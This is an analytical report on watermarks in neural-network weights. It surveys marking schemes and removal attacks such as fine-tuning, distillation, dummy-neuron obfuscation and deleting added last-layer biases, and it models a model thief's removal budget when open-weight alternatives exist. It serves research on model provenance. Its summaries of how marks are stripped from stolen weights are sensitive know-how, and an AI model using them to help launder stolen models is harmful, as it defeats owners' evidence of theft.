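# Open-Weight and Distilled Models as the Baseline for Judging Watermark Removal by a Model Thief

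## Watermarks in model weights and the comparison with retraining

A trained neural network is stored as a long list of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the network does its task well, and the finished weights are most of what a developer gets for the money spent on data, engineers and computing time. Anyone with a copy can run the model, alter it or sell access to it without having paid for any of that. A watermark in the weights (a mark, for short) is a secret signal that the developer plants in the model to recognise a copy later and prove where it came from. It gives the owner evidence after a theft, which may deter some thieves and help in court against others, but it does not stop anyone from taking the weights.

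Model weights leak from companies through employees who mishandle them and through cyberattacks, according to *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025). Its example of a leak by an employee dates from January 2024, when an anonymous user posted an internal large language model from the French company Mistral on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, under the name miqu-1-70b. In a statement that appears in VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer and said that the leaked copy carried a watermark. A more recent example involves a cyberattack on Fireworks AI, an American startup. The company confirmed on November 10, 2026 that intruders had reached some customers' datasets and incomplete model weights, according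 to *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026).

"Watermark" has two meanings in AI. A mark in the weights identifies the model itself. A text watermark, probably the better-known kind, is a statistical pattern in the words a language model produces, often made by nudging the probability of each next word. It lets someone detect that a machine wrote a passage. Xu and colleagues sort methods by whether they identify a model or trace text, because the mechanics overlap. Some schemes train a text watermark into the weights but are still meant to trace text. The researchers also use "fingerprint" as a wider term, for planted signals, which are the same thing as marks, and for traits that a model has anyway from its training.

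### Two ways to check a suspect model

Suppose a company has trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour pictures in ten classes, and suspects that a competitor's online service runs a stolen copy. The company can check by sending pictures to the service if it watermarked the classifier during training. Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, did this by adding 100 abstract images to the training data, each labelled with a random class (one was labelled "automobile"), so that the classifier memorised the labels. The owner can later send these images to the suspect service and see whether it returns the same labels. The watermarked classifiers returned all 100 labels, while an unmarked classifier matched 7%. The two were about equally accurate on ordinary pictures, at 93.8% with the watermark and 93.4% without, so a customer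 would not notice the difference.

If the company can get hold of the suspect weights, it can read a mark directly. Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, published the first scheme of this sort. They take one layer of the network, average its filters into a shorter list of numbers *w*, and keep secret a table of random numbers *X* with one row for each bit of a message. The owner reads bit *j* of the message like this:

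$$b_j = 1 \text{ if } \sum_i X_{ji} w_i \ge 0, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

The owner multiplies the numbers from the layer by the *j*-th row of the secret table, adds up the results and looks at the sign. During training, a penalty pushes *w* until every sum has the sign that the message requires. A large network has many more weights than its task needs, so it can satisfy the penalty and still learn the task. With a 256-bit message in place, the classifier's error was 7.97%, against 8.04% without. An unmarked network would match about half the bits by chance. Uchida and colleagues also pointed out that an owner who gives each recipient a copy with its own message can find out whose copy leaked.

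A thief may have damaged the watermark, so the owner has to accept a partial match above some threshold. Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *SoK*, set their thresholds by trying 100 random keys on 30 unmarked CIFAR-10 classifiers and choosing a level that such a classifier would exceed only 5% of the time. The threshold was about 15% of the planted answers for the Adi scheme and about 58% of the bits for the Uchida scheme. In a real dispute, an owner would probably check both the model's answers and its weights. Yan, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation*, describe an owner who first collects evidence by querying the service and then gains access to the weights through law enforcement.

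### What a removal attack has to achieve

A removal attack is any change to a stolen model that aims to make its mark undetectable while keeping the model useful. The definition includes usefulness because setting every weight to zero would erase any mark but also destroy the model. The thief can train the model a little further so that it forgets the planted behaviour (fine-tuning), delete some of the weights (pruning), or store the weights less precisely (quantisation). A more drastic method is distillation, in which the thief trains another network on the stolen model's answers. In the threat model of *SEAL* (2025), a marking scheme for language models, the thief has all the weights and can use two forms of fine-tuning, distillation, quantisation, and merging the model with others.

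Lukas and colleagues allowed the stolen model to lose up to five percentage points of accuracy before they counted the attack as a failure. They don't derive the figure, but about five points has since been the customary limit. Some recent results are well outside it. In *ArmSSL* (2026), which presents a watermark for pre-trained image encoders, an attacker who knew every detail of the mark could remove it on some datasets, but only with a 20% drop in accuracy. The paper treats this as a success for the watermark because the thief wanted a high-performing model to profit from.

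### The thief who starts over

No watermark can stop someone who is able to build an equally good model independently. The owner's check must not flag a classifier that a competitor trained honestly, or it is worthless as evidence. It therefore won't flag a new classifier that a thief trains from scratch without using the stolen file, because nothing in that classifier came from the marked one either.

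Adi and colleagues defined a mark as unremovable if no attacker with a feasible amount of computing time, even one who knows the marking method, can turn the marked model into one that is about as accurate and fails the owner's check. They saw two trivial ways around any such requirement. An attacker could submit a useless model with no mark, which the accuracy condition rules out, or train a new model from scratch. They conceded that an attacker who retrains with unlimited computing power and unlimited access to correctly labelled data "will thus always be able to cheat." They therefore limited the attacker's running time, which their security proof also requires, and noted that one could limit the data instead.

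If any attacker can avoid a watermark by training a comparable model from scratch, the most an owner can ask is that removing the watermark costs at least as much as that training. A watermark that meets this condition is strong enough under the retraining standard.

The version based on data appears in *REFIT* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2021). Earlier studies had often given the attacker as much training data as the owner. Chen and colleagues objected that someone with enough data to train a good model has little reason to risk stealing one, so they studied attackers with much less. When the attacker had a fifth of the training set for CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes, plain fine-tuning could remove the watermark but could also lower accuracy by 5%, so they added techniques to preserve the model's performance during the attack.

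Lukas and colleagues call an attack efficient if it uses few resources, such as running time, compared with retraining from scratch. They call it fast if it takes less than 25% of the training time and slow if it takes more than 75%. Training a classifier on ImageNet, a dataset of over 1.2 million images, took them about 100 hours on one rented processor and cost $43. An attack by transfer learning, which starts from a model pre-trained on a different task and trains it on the stolen model's answers, took 23 hours and cost about $10. Transfer learning combined with label smoothing, which softens the answers used in training, removed the watermarks of all eleven marking schemes they tested.

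They gave their attacker unlimited computing power, measured running times only to judge how practical an attack was, and concluded that computing costs are too small to deter anyone. That is hard to dispute when the cost is $43. They still recommended that future work report the running time of every attack relative to retraining, and a year later another group set a hard limit on that ratio.

### The one-hour test

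In *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing*, Bansal, Chiang and colleagues (2022) proposed a watermark that is mathematically guaranteed to survive as long as the attacker moves the weights by less than a certain total distance. Ordinary attacks cover that distance in 0.03 to 0.3 of a pass through the training data, so the guarantee alone offers little protection against a real thief. The group therefore also tested the watermark on a CIFAR-10 classifier against eleven attacks from the Lukas toolbox, with a time limit of one hour. They chose that limit because training the classifier from scratch takes about an hour, and they reasoned that an attacker with more time would do better to train a new one.

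An attack succeeded if, within the hour, it produced a classifier with more than 82% accuracy on ordinary pictures and less than 30% on the mark. The 82% follows the five-point convention, roughly, since the marked classifier in the paper's main experiments scored 86.0%. The 30% threshold also comes from the work of Lukas and colleagues. Owner and attacker each had half of the training data. The mark was a set of images with planted answers, which the owner could check by querying the model or, with access to the weights, by adding random noise to many copies of them and taking the median score. Five attacks defeated one of the two checks in time:

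| Attack | Check by query | Check with weights | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune all layers | defeated in 99 seconds | mark at 96% | +4.0 points |
| Fine-tune last layer | mark at 62% | defeated in 813 seconds | +2.2 points |
| Reset last layer, retrain all layers | mark at 56% | defeated in 34 seconds | +1.2 points |
| Reset last layer, retrain only that layer | mark at 100% | defeated in 32 seconds | +0.3 points |
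| Adversarial training (on deliberately distorted images) | defeated in 530 seconds | mark at 100% | −3.7 points |

The other six attacks defeated neither check. Two of them, shuffling the network's features and pruning its weights, finished within seconds and left the watermark at 100% on both checks. No attack beat both checks within the hour, so the watermark survived by the test's standard.

It held less firmly than that suggests. A thief who offers the model only as an online service is tested by query first, and 99 seconds of fine-tuning was enough to pass that test. The fine-tuning also improved the classifier, because the attacker had fresh data to train on. Bansal and colleagues ran each of the eleven attacks only on its own, although the Lukas study had already found that attacks in sequence can remove marks that survive each attack separately. Fine-tuning all layers and then resetting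 the last one would take little more than two minutes, but whether this would have worked is unknown. In the paper's main experiments, one form of distillation with added regularisation (a penalty that pushes the weights away from their old values) left the CIFAR-10 mark at 27% by query and 0% with the weights. Both are under the 30% line, but the table doesn't list accuracy on ordinary pictures, which is needed to apply the 82% floor.

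The one-hour limit was reasonable for this experiment because the attacker had as much data as the owner and could have trained an equivalent classifier in that time. But Chen and colleagues would say that such an attacker had no reason to steal the model.

By 2023 the limit had become part of how the attacker was described. Yan and colleagues give a thief two primary constraints, which are that hiding the mark should require no more resources than training a network from scratch and that the model's usefulness should show no clear decrease. Their own attack was well within both limits. It adds dummy neurons, extra units whose effects cancel out, so that the network gives exactly the same answers as before but the owner's procedure for reading the weights no longer works. The attack needs no training, and it defeated nine published schemes. An owner who still has the original marked model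 can find the dummy neurons, delete them and recover the mark.

### The option that the standard leaves out

The retraining standard limits the thief to an hour of computing for a small image classifier, but the choice of limit matters much more for large models. Bansal and colleagues cite an estimate of $4.6 million for the computing used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, excluding data and staff. By the retraining standard, the owner of such a model should prepare for a thief willing to spend millions of dollars on removal, and should consider any watermark that can be removed for less too weak.

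That conclusion also assumes that a thief who cannot use the stolen model must train a comparable one from scratch. These papers make this assumption when they compare watermark removal with retraining, and they do not defend it. There was reason to doubt it as early as 2018, when Adi and colleagues remarked that the most accurate image-recognition system of the day was free to download. Lukas and colleagues pointed to websites that share pre-trained models for free, but they saw those models as raw material for a removal attack. Neither group considered a thief who uses the free model instead of the stolen one.

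## The thief's next-best option and the removal budget

More recent papers state the assumption openly. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) assume that a thief who sells access to a stolen language model cannot run a different model of the same quality. They note that the thief could hide a mark by having a second model rephrase every answer, but that needing an equally good second model "defeats the purpose of stealing" the first.

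Liu, Shin and Wang (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, assume that the thief can't afford to train an equivalent model from scratch or distil one on a large scale. They reason that an equivalent model would cost at least about as much as legitimate development, leaving "no economic incentive for model theft". The same reasoning applies to a thief who can download a model that is nearly as good, but their threat model omits downloading. Their introduction does describe gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download) that runs on a single 80 GB processor.

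Banerjee writes in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short and by its own account hasty blog post, that some states might pay $100 million or more for the weights of a leading model, but that those weights "aren't that valuable on the margin" if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind. This argument is about what a thief gains by stealing, but it also limits what a thief would pay to remove a watermark, and a simple model shows by how much.

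### The choice after the theft

The framework is this report's own, but it starts from an idea in economics. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumes that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else. For someone who has stolen a model, the alternative is using a different model.

Suppose the thief already has the model file and knows that it carries a mark. Let *V* be the stolen model's monetary value to the thief. If the thief runs it with the mark in place, the owner traces it with probability *p*. If so, the thief loses *F* in damages, penalties and lost business. On average, running the marked model leaves the thief with *V* − *pF*.

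The thief could instead remove the mark, which costs *R* and usually damages the model a little, lowering its value by *d*. If the removal is complete, the owner can no longer trace the model, and the thief ends up with *V* − *d* − *R*.

The thief could instead leave the stolen file alone and use an open-weight model, a distilled model or one trained from scratch. *A* is the highest net value among these alternatives (value to the thief minus cost), where cost includes any legal risk. A distilled model here is one the thief trains on answers from a stronger model available as a service. Training a model on the stolen model's own answers counts as a removal attack, as in the earlier studies.

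Removing the mark makes sense only if it leaves the thief at least as well off as both other options:

$$V - d - R \ge V - pF \quad \text{and} \quad V - d - R \ge A.$$

The first condition means that *R* can be at most *pF* − *d*, and the second that it can be at most *V* − *A* − *d*. Both have to hold, so the most that a rational thief would spend is

$$R^* = \min(pF,\; V - A) - d.$$

This is the removal budget, or zero if the formula gives a negative number. A thief who would otherwise run the marked model saves *pF* by removing the mark, and one who would otherwise switch to another model saves *V* − *A*. In both cases, the lost quality is subtracted from the saving.

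Yan and colleagues use a similar term, "attack budget", for the lost usefulness, training cost, data access and knowledge of the watermark that an attack requires. Lost usefulness is *d* in the formula. The thief's removal budget has to cover the other three.

The formula assumes that the thief cares only about average gains and losses and can estimate all the quantities. It also uses the model's value to the thief, which can be far below its value to the owner. Banerjee points out that a state such as Russia lacks the computing infrastructure to offer a stolen model to the public at a price that could compete with OpenAI's.

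### Retraining as a special case

Write *V*ᵢ for the value of alternative *i* and *C*ᵢ for its cost. Since *A* is the largest *V*ᵢ − *C*ᵢ, subtracting it from *V* gives

$$V - A = \min_i \left[ (V - V_i) + C_i \right].$$

The value gap, *V* − *V*ᵢ, is the capability gap between the two models expressed in money. For each alternative, the thief adds the value gap to the cost, and the smallest total sets the limit. A somewhat worse model that costs almost nothing can therefore lower the limit much more than a perfect but very expensive replacement.

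If the thief's only alternative is to train an equally good model from scratch, the value gap is zero and *V* − *A* is the cost of training. If the expected loss from tracing is at least that large and removal does no damage, the removal budget equals the training cost, which is the retraining standard. The formula is based on the same reasoning as that standard, that a thief facing higher costs would "just train his own copy" (*Fine-tuning Is Not Enough*, 2020), but it also includes other alternatives.

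A thief can also walk away and use no model, so *A* is never below zero and the budget never exceeds *V* − *d*. Someone who expects to earn $1 million from a stolen copy of GPT-3 won't spend $4.6 million on removing its watermark. The retraining standard can therefore overstate a small-time thief's budget even if no open-weight or other language model is available.

Two earlier papers treat watermark removal as a game between owner and attacker, but neither seems to give the attacker another model to fall back on. Lukas and colleagues used a game to choose the settings for their attacks and watermarks. Their attacker scores the accuracy of the cleaned classifier if the attack succeeds and zero if it fails. But an attacker who could download a classifier with 90% accuracy would still have that classifier after a failed attack. *An Information Asymmetry Game for Trigger-based DNN Model Watermarking*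 (2025) estimates the best budget for an attacker who prunes the model, and the estimate was close to its experimental results. The outcome in its game depends on the watermark's sparsity and strength and the cost of removal.

### An example in millions of dollars

The following numbers are purely illustrative. The stolen model is worth 120 to the thief, and removing the mark would lower that by 2. The owner would trace a marked copy with probability 0.5, at a loss to the thief of 240, so the expected loss from tracing is 120. The thief has these alternatives:

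| Alternative | Value | Cost | Value minus cost | Value gap plus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 120 | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| Open-weight model | 111 | 1 | 110 | 10 |
| Distilled model | 115 | 3 | 112 | 8 |

If retraining is the only alternative, *V* − *A* is 100. That is less than the expected loss from tracing, so the budget is 100 − 2 = 98. Once the open-weight model is available, *V* − *A* drops to 10 and the budget to 8. The distilled model lowers the budget further, to 6.

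The open-weight model is worth only 7.5% less than the stolen one, so its availability cuts the removal budget by more than 90%. Once the thief has this option, the cost of retraining no longer affects the budget. Even if that cost rose from 100 to 1,000, the thief would still spend no more than 6 on removing the watermark.

However, this argument depends heavily on how far the alternatives trail the stolen model in value, which is an empirical question. If the open-weight model were worth 60 instead of 111, and nobody could distil a better one, the budget would be 59.

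Suppose that the expected loss from tracing is 2 instead of 120, perhaps because the thief runs the model in-house, where the owner can't query it. The budget is then min(2, 8) − 2 = 0. The thief wouldn't bother to remove the mark even if it cost nothing, because the damage to the model would cancel the benefit. The thief uses the marked model and ends up with 118, more than the 112 from the distilled model.

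### Why a smaller budget doesn't always protect the owner

In that last case the thief's budget is as small as it can be, and the owner is no better protected than if the model had no mark. Predicting what a thief will do also requires *K*, the actual cost of the cheapest attack that works. Compared with having a free, unmarked copy, the thief loses *pF* by running the marked model, *K* + *d* by removing the mark, and *V* − *A* by switching to the best alternative. A rational thief picks the option with the smallest loss.

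In the example, with all three alternatives available, this gives:

| Expected loss from tracing | Cost of removal | Removal budget | What the thief does | Thief's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 4 | 6 | Removes the mark | 6 |
| 120 | 7 | 6 | Uses the distilled model | 8 |
| 5 | 7 | 3 | Uses the marked model | 5 |

The mark in the second row costs 7 to remove, against 100 for training a new model, so it fails the retraining standard, but it still keeps the thief from using the stolen model. A mark that is fairly cheap to remove can therefore deter a thief if the owner is likely to trace the copy and the consequences are serious. In the third row the consequences aren't serious, so the same mark doesn't deter the thief.

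Removal may cost less than even a small budget, as with the $10 attack on an ImageNet classifier (first row). Removal from a large language model will often cost more, but if it costs $50,000, a fall in the thief's budget from $98 million to $6 million doesn't help the owner, because the thief can still afford removal.

The much heavier penalties an owner might seek would discourage an offence, but they would also encourage those who commit it anyway to spend more on hiding it. Sanchirico (2006), in *Detection Avoidance*, calls this well-known side effect the detection avoidance principle. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, concludes that the highest possible fine isn't always the best one when offenders can pay to lower their chance of being caught.

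As the expected loss from tracing rises from 2 to 8, the thief's removal budget rises from 0 to 6. It then stops rising, because the thief would rather switch to the distilled model than spend more. If retraining were the only alternative, the budget would keep rising until the expected loss reached 100. A good alternative therefore limits how much more a thief will spend on removal when penalties get heavier.

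In the formula, doubling the chance of tracing has the same effect as doubling the loss, but real thieves may react differently. Becker reports that people with judicial experience generally believe the probability of conviction affects the number of offences more than the severity of punishment does. If this holds for model thieves, an owner should care more about being able to check suspect models than about the size of damages. To run any check, whether by query or on the weights, the owner must know which models to check.

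### What a narrow gap leaves to protect

In the example, a perfect mark, one that nobody can remove and that always leads to a ruinous penalty, would deprive the thief of only 8, which is what the thief gains from the stolen model over the distilled one. If retraining were the only alternative, the same mark would deprive the thief of 100. A narrow gap between the stolen model and the thief's next-best option therefore makes a strong enough mark easier to build but also less useful.

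If the thief would otherwise sell access to a distilled model that is nearly as good, the owner also faces almost the same competitor with or without the theft. Patent courts have to make this kind of comparison when they calculate a patent owner's losses from infringement. In the Federal Circuit's *Grain Processing Corp. v. American Maize-Products Co.* (1999), the infringing product was a food additive made from starch. The patent owner, Grain Processing, wanted its lost profits, plus a 28% royalty on any sales that these didn't cover.

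American Maize could have switched to a process that didn't infringe the patent. It perfected that process in two weeks by adding one enzyme, and paid 2.3% more to produce an additive that its customers couldn't tell from the old one. The trial court therefore awarded no lost profits and a royalty of only 3%, reasoning that American Maize would have switched if the patent owner had asked for more. The appeals court agreed, writing that only a comparison with the "next-best available alternative(s)" reveals the market value of the owner's exclusive right. In the terms used above, the value gap was zero and the cost was 2.3%.

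The Federal Circuit also said that an alternative must have been available at the time, not "only theoretically possible." The same should apply to a thief's alternatives. An open-weight model that comes out next year, or that the thief lacks the hardware to run, doesn't lower the budget today. The case also shows why a gap in value can differ from a measured gap in ability. The chemical property that kept the new additive outside the patent made no difference to any customer, and some of the benchmark points that separate two AI models may not matter to a thief's customers either.

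The comparison with patents is imperfect. Grain Processing didn't accuse its competitor of infringing deliberately, but a thief acts deliberately, and a court may punish that. The owner of a stolen model can also lose far more than the thief gains, for instance if the thief posts the file for anyone to download.

A buyer of stolen weights would reason like the thief. A government with access to the same alternatives would pay at most 8 for a clean copy of the model in the example, even if the model is worth 120 to it. This is why Banerjee doubts the $100 million.

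A narrow gap also leaves less room for damage during removal. When the thief has a good alternative, an attack can be pointless even if the cleaned model still works well. Suppose removal lowers the stolen model's value by 9 instead of 2. The cleaned model is then worth 111, while the distilled one is worth 112 after its cost, so the thief would turn down the attack even if it were free. If retraining were the only alternative, the same attack would be worth paying up to 91 for.

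### Before the theft

All of this concerns a thief who already has the file. What the theft cost no longer matters at that point, because the thief can't get the money back. Before the theft it does matter. Let *S* be the cost of stealing the model, including the risk of being caught in the act. Stealing pays only if

$$S + \min(pF,\; K + d) < V - A.$$

Suppose that stealing the model in the example costs 5 and removing the mark costs 2. Including the damage of 2, the thief would pay 9 for an advantage of 8, and so has no reason to steal. But if the thief has already stolen the model, perhaps after misjudging the cost of removal, the 5 is already spent. Removing the mark now costs 4, including the damage, while switching to the distilled model costs 8, so the thief removes the mark.

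Removal therefore has to cost more than 1 if the owner wants to make this theft unprofitable in advance, and more than 6 if the owner wants to stop a thief who already has the file.

The alternatives can also improve between the theft and the use of the model. Suppose someone pays 50 to steal the model when retraining is the only alternative, and the open-weight model comes out a month later. The thief's budget for removal is now 8. The 50 already spent doesn't raise it, although people are often reluctant to abandon something they have spent a lot on.

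Stealing sometimes costs almost nothing, as it did for the employee who leaked Mistral's model. Liu and colleagues mention LLaMA, which Meta released only to approved researchers but which appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent within days. They also count as thieves people who obtain the weights legally, by accepting a licence for personal use, and then break its terms. Because stealing costs all these people so little, their decisions before and after the theft are practically the same.

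When stealing is expensive, those who still do it are not a random sample of potential thieves. In the example, nobody seeking profit would pay more than 8 to steal the model. If an intruder has clearly spent much more than that, the owner should suspect that the intruder misjudged the alternatives or values the model for some unusual reason. Banerjee sees decent value in stealing an unreleased model if it speeds up AI research. An owner who estimates the removal budget from an ordinary competitor's alternatives could badly misjudge how much such a thief would spend.

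### When removal is incomplete

An attack may weaken a mark without erasing it. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) describes a mark that appears as a statistical pattern in a model's replies on a chosen subject or in a chosen language (French in the tests). Further training on overlapping material weakened the pattern in each reply, but the owner could still detect it reliably by combining the replies to 1,000 queries. Instructing the model to answer in English didn't hide the mark either.

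Combining replies works because random variation partly cancels out while the pattern adds up. If the replies are independent, the strength of the evidence grows with the square root of their number. An attack that halves the pattern in each reply means the owner needs four times as many replies to be equally sure, and one that leaves a tenth of the pattern means the owner needs a hundred times as many. A thief who offers a public service can limit each customer's queries, but will find it hard to limit the owner's total without turning away paying customers.

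Let *q* be the chance that the owner still traces the model after the attack. The thief then expects to lose *qF* on top of everything else, and the budget becomes

$$R^* = \min(pF,\; V - A) - d - qF.$$

In the example, *F* is 240, so each percentage point of remaining risk lowers the budget by 2.4. A risk of 2% cuts the budget from 6 to 1.2, and a risk of 2.5% brings it to zero. If retraining were the only alternative, the thief could accept a risk of almost 41% before giving up on removal. A good alternative therefore makes thieves much less willing to use an attack that leaves some risk.

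Studies of watermark removal often use a looser criterion. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), which presents a watermark for language models, treats removal as successful once the owner's test, set to falsely flag 1% of innocent texts, detects only half of the stolen model's texts. That might satisfy a thief who publishes a single text, but probably not one who publishes thousands, because the owner can test many of them.

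The thief also has to estimate the remaining risk without being able to run the owner's check. Nasery and colleagues assume that the thief knows how the marking method works but not the owner's secret random choices, and *WoE Wrote It?* makes a similar assumption. Such a thief can plant similar marks in other models and practise removing them. If the owner traces half of the copies whose mark survives, a 2.5% risk means the attack fails one time in twenty. To be 95% confident that an attack fails no more often than that, the thief would need about 59 successful trials in a row. If retraining were the only alternative, two would be enough. The thief has to pay for these trials out of the same budget.

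## What an available open model does to proofs of unremovability

A thief learns from practice runs only about the attacks tried, and an owner's tests have the same limit. A proof could cover every attack, including those nobody has thought of yet. Christ, Gunn and colleagues (2024) offer one for language models in *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*. They had in mind a developer who publishes a marked model and wants to recognise its text later, but a thief who steals a model has the same access to its weights as someone who downloads a published one.

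### The removability game

Cryptographers often define security as a game between a challenger, who plays the owner's part, and an adversary. Here it has four steps:

1. The challenger draws a secret key at random.
2. The challenger picks an original model and uses the key to make a marked copy.
3. The adversary receives the marked copy, without the key or the original, and hands back a model.
4. The adversary wins if the owner's detector does not flag that model and its quality loss, compared with the original, is no more than a fixed allowance *ℓ*.

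A mark is unremovable for a given *ℓ* if no adversary with feasible computing time has more than a negligible chance of winning. The allowance serves the same purpose as the five-point limit in the earlier experiments. Christ and colleagues also require the mark to be sound, meaning the detector almost never flags a model chosen independently of the key.

The third step doesn't restrict how the adversary obtains the model it returns, which can be an altered version of the marked copy or a completely different model.

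### Noise in the last layer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its last layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and tokens with higher scores are more likely to come next. In some models, part of the score is a bias that is the same in every context. Christ and colleagues draw a random number for each token from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation *ε*, and add it to that token's bias. The list of these numbers, Δ, is the key.

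To check a suspect model with biases *z*, the owner subtracts the original biases *w*\* and takes the inner product with the key:

$$(z - w^*) \cdot \Delta = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (z_i - w^*_i)\,\Delta_i \;\ge\; \tau \varepsilon^2 n.$$

Here *n* is the size of the vocabulary and *τ* is a threshold between 0 and 1. An unmodified copy of the marked model scores about *ε*²*n*, and the original model scores zero. The suspect's biases must also lie within a set distance of the marked ones. If the owner has only text from the suspect model, they can estimate the same score by adding up the entries of Δ for the distinct tokens in the text.

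The thief holds the marked biases, *w*\* + Δ, and has to move them back towards *w*\* until the score drops below the threshold. The two points are about *ε*√*n* apart, so a thief who knew the direction would need a step no longer than that. But in a space with thousands of dimensions, a guessed direction is almost at right angles to the correct one, and a step of length *r* typically moves the biases only *r*/√*n* in the correct direction. Covering a given share of *ε*√*n* by guessing therefore takes a step that is the same share of *εn*, which is √*n* times as long as the step needed when the direction is known.

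Lucky guesses have to be allowed for in the proof, which lowers the minimum step to the order of *εn*/√(log *n*). Removal therefore requires a change larger than the mark by a factor of nearly √*n*. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, √*n* is about 224, and the logarithm reduces the factor to roughly 70, ignoring constants. A change that large takes the model far from the original, and distance from the original is the proof's measure of lost quality.

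### Tests on two OPT models

Christ and colleagues tested the scheme on OPT-1.3B and OPT-6.7B, two open-weight models from Meta. They used the models to generate stories, essays and code of up to 300 tokens. On the smaller model, the text detector found at least 80% of the marked responses once *ε* reached 0.5.

The removal attack on the larger model added fresh random noise to the marked biases. Another language model graded the resulting text out of 100, and unmarked text scored about 60.

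| Standard deviation of the added noise | Result |
|---|---|
| Equal to *ε* | detector still finds over 80% of responses when *ε* is 0.6 or more |
| Twice *ε* | quality is zero at *ε* = 1, and the detector still finds at least half |
| Five times *ε* | quality is close to zero when *ε* is 0.6 or more |

The heaviest noise defeated the detector, but partly because the model had become so repetitive that most responses contained fewer than 20 distinct tokens.

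These results fit the theory, but they provide little evidence about a capable thief, because random noise is an attack that the geometry makes hopeless. Christ and colleagues also acknowledge that the guarantee is weaker at realistic sizes. At *ε* = 0.3, their bound on missed detections is informative only for texts with at least about 125 distinct tokens, and most of their responses had fewer than 100.

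A much better attack was also available, because the original OPT-6.7B is free to download. An adversary could have submitted it and won the game with no loss of quality. The experiment rules this out by treating the original as secret, as it would be if the developer had released only the watermarked copy.

### What the adversary may not know

The proof assumes that, after seeing the marked copy, the adversary's beliefs about the original biases follow a normal distribution centred on the marked ones. Under this assumption, the marked copy is the adversary's best guess, and the original is equally likely to lie in any direction from it.

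Christ and colleagues need this assumption to exclude an adversary who trains a new model. Adi and colleagues had excluded that adversary by limiting computing time. Abdalla and Vershynin (2025) also exclude it from their proof in *LLM Watermarking Using Mixtures and Statistical-to-Computational Gaps*. *GaussMark* (2025), which presents another scheme that adds random noise to weights, makes the same concession.

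An adversary only needs to have another good language model, and can download one. Excluding adversaries who can train such a model is therefore a bigger restriction than it sounds, even though few thieves could afford the training.

### Handing back a downloaded model

Suppose the game measures quality by what a model can do, for instance by its score on a benchmark. Let *g* be the capability gap between the original and the best open-weight model. The adversary throws the marked copy away and hands back the open-weight model. Its developers had no access to the owner's key, so a sound detector almost certainly won't flag it. The quality loss is *g*, and the adversary wins whenever

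$$g \le \ell.$$

This argument doesn't depend on how the mark works, so a better marking scheme can't avoid it. If the allowance is five points and an open-weight model trails the marked model by three, no sound mark is unremovable. The argument doesn't apply to an open-weight model trained on the marked model's answers. That model may have picked up traces of the mark, so soundness doesn't stop the detector from flagging it.

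This adversary hasn't removed the watermark from the stolen file, which is as heavily marked as before, and the owner can still prove where it came from. This suggests a better definition of unremovability, under which having the marked copy should not help the adversary produce a better unmarked model than it could have obtained without it. If the open-weight model is the best it could have obtained, this amounts to setting *ℓ* just below *g*. A meaningful guarantee therefore covers only the margin by which the original outperforms the best open-weight model.

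The owner loses little by accepting the smaller allowance, because a thief who wants performance would download the free model rather than use an attack that lowers quality by more than *g*. Adi and colleagues asked how much someone can change a model before the owner can no longer claim it. For such a thief, that question matters only for changes that lower quality by less than *g*.

However, the margin depends on what other developers release. A mark might be unremovable with an allowance of five points when the gap is eight. If a new open-weight model then narrows the gap to four, the guarantee no longer holds at that allowance, even though the mark and the marked model are unchanged.

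### Distance and quality

The downloaded model is not strictly a counterexample to the theorem, which measures quality loss as the straight-line distance between two lists of biases. A model with another architecture may have a different vocabulary or no such biases, and then the distance is undefined. Even if the lists have the same length, the distance between them means little, because the biases only work together with the rest of each network. The guarantee from Bansal and colleagues is also about distance between weights, so it doesn't cover an independent model either.

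Both theorems therefore remain true when good open-weight models exist. But a thief's customers care about what the model can do, and two models can be equally good with completely different weights. Even within one architecture, the distance between weights is at best a rough guide to quality. The theorem's allowance is tens of times the size of the mark, while in the OPT tests noise only twice the size of the mark ruined the text. Under any measure based on performance, using the downloaded model is again a valid attack, and it succeeds if the performance gap is small enough.

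### When the base model is public

The thief is in a much stronger position if the owner built the stolen model by fine-tuning a public one. The public base model has the same architecture and vocabulary, so its biases give the thief a second estimate of the original biases. This directly violates the assumption behind the proof.

Suppose that fine-tuning shifted each bias by a random amount with standard deviation *σ*. The best way to combine the two estimates is to weight each by its accuracy, which puts a share

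$$a = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \varepsilon^2}$$

on the marked biases and the rest on the base's. On average, the owner's score then falls to a fraction *a* of what an untouched copy would get. If fine-tuning moved the biases a third as much as the mark did, only 10% of the score is left. The squared distance from the original falls to the same fraction, so by the theorem's own measure, removing the mark improves the model. A thief who wants no trace at all can copy the base's biases outright and undo the fine-tuning in that one place. Either way, the thief keeps the rest of the fine-tuned network, which a thief who switches to the base would lose.

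In practice, removing the watermark is often even easier. *OpenMarkX* (Xue, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that most open-weight language models, including the LLaMA, Qwen and Mistral families, have no biases in the last layer, so the owner has to add them to use the scheme. The thief can see the added biases and delete them, which restores the original model exactly. The thief doesn't need the base model's weights for this, only the knowledge that such models normally have no biases there.

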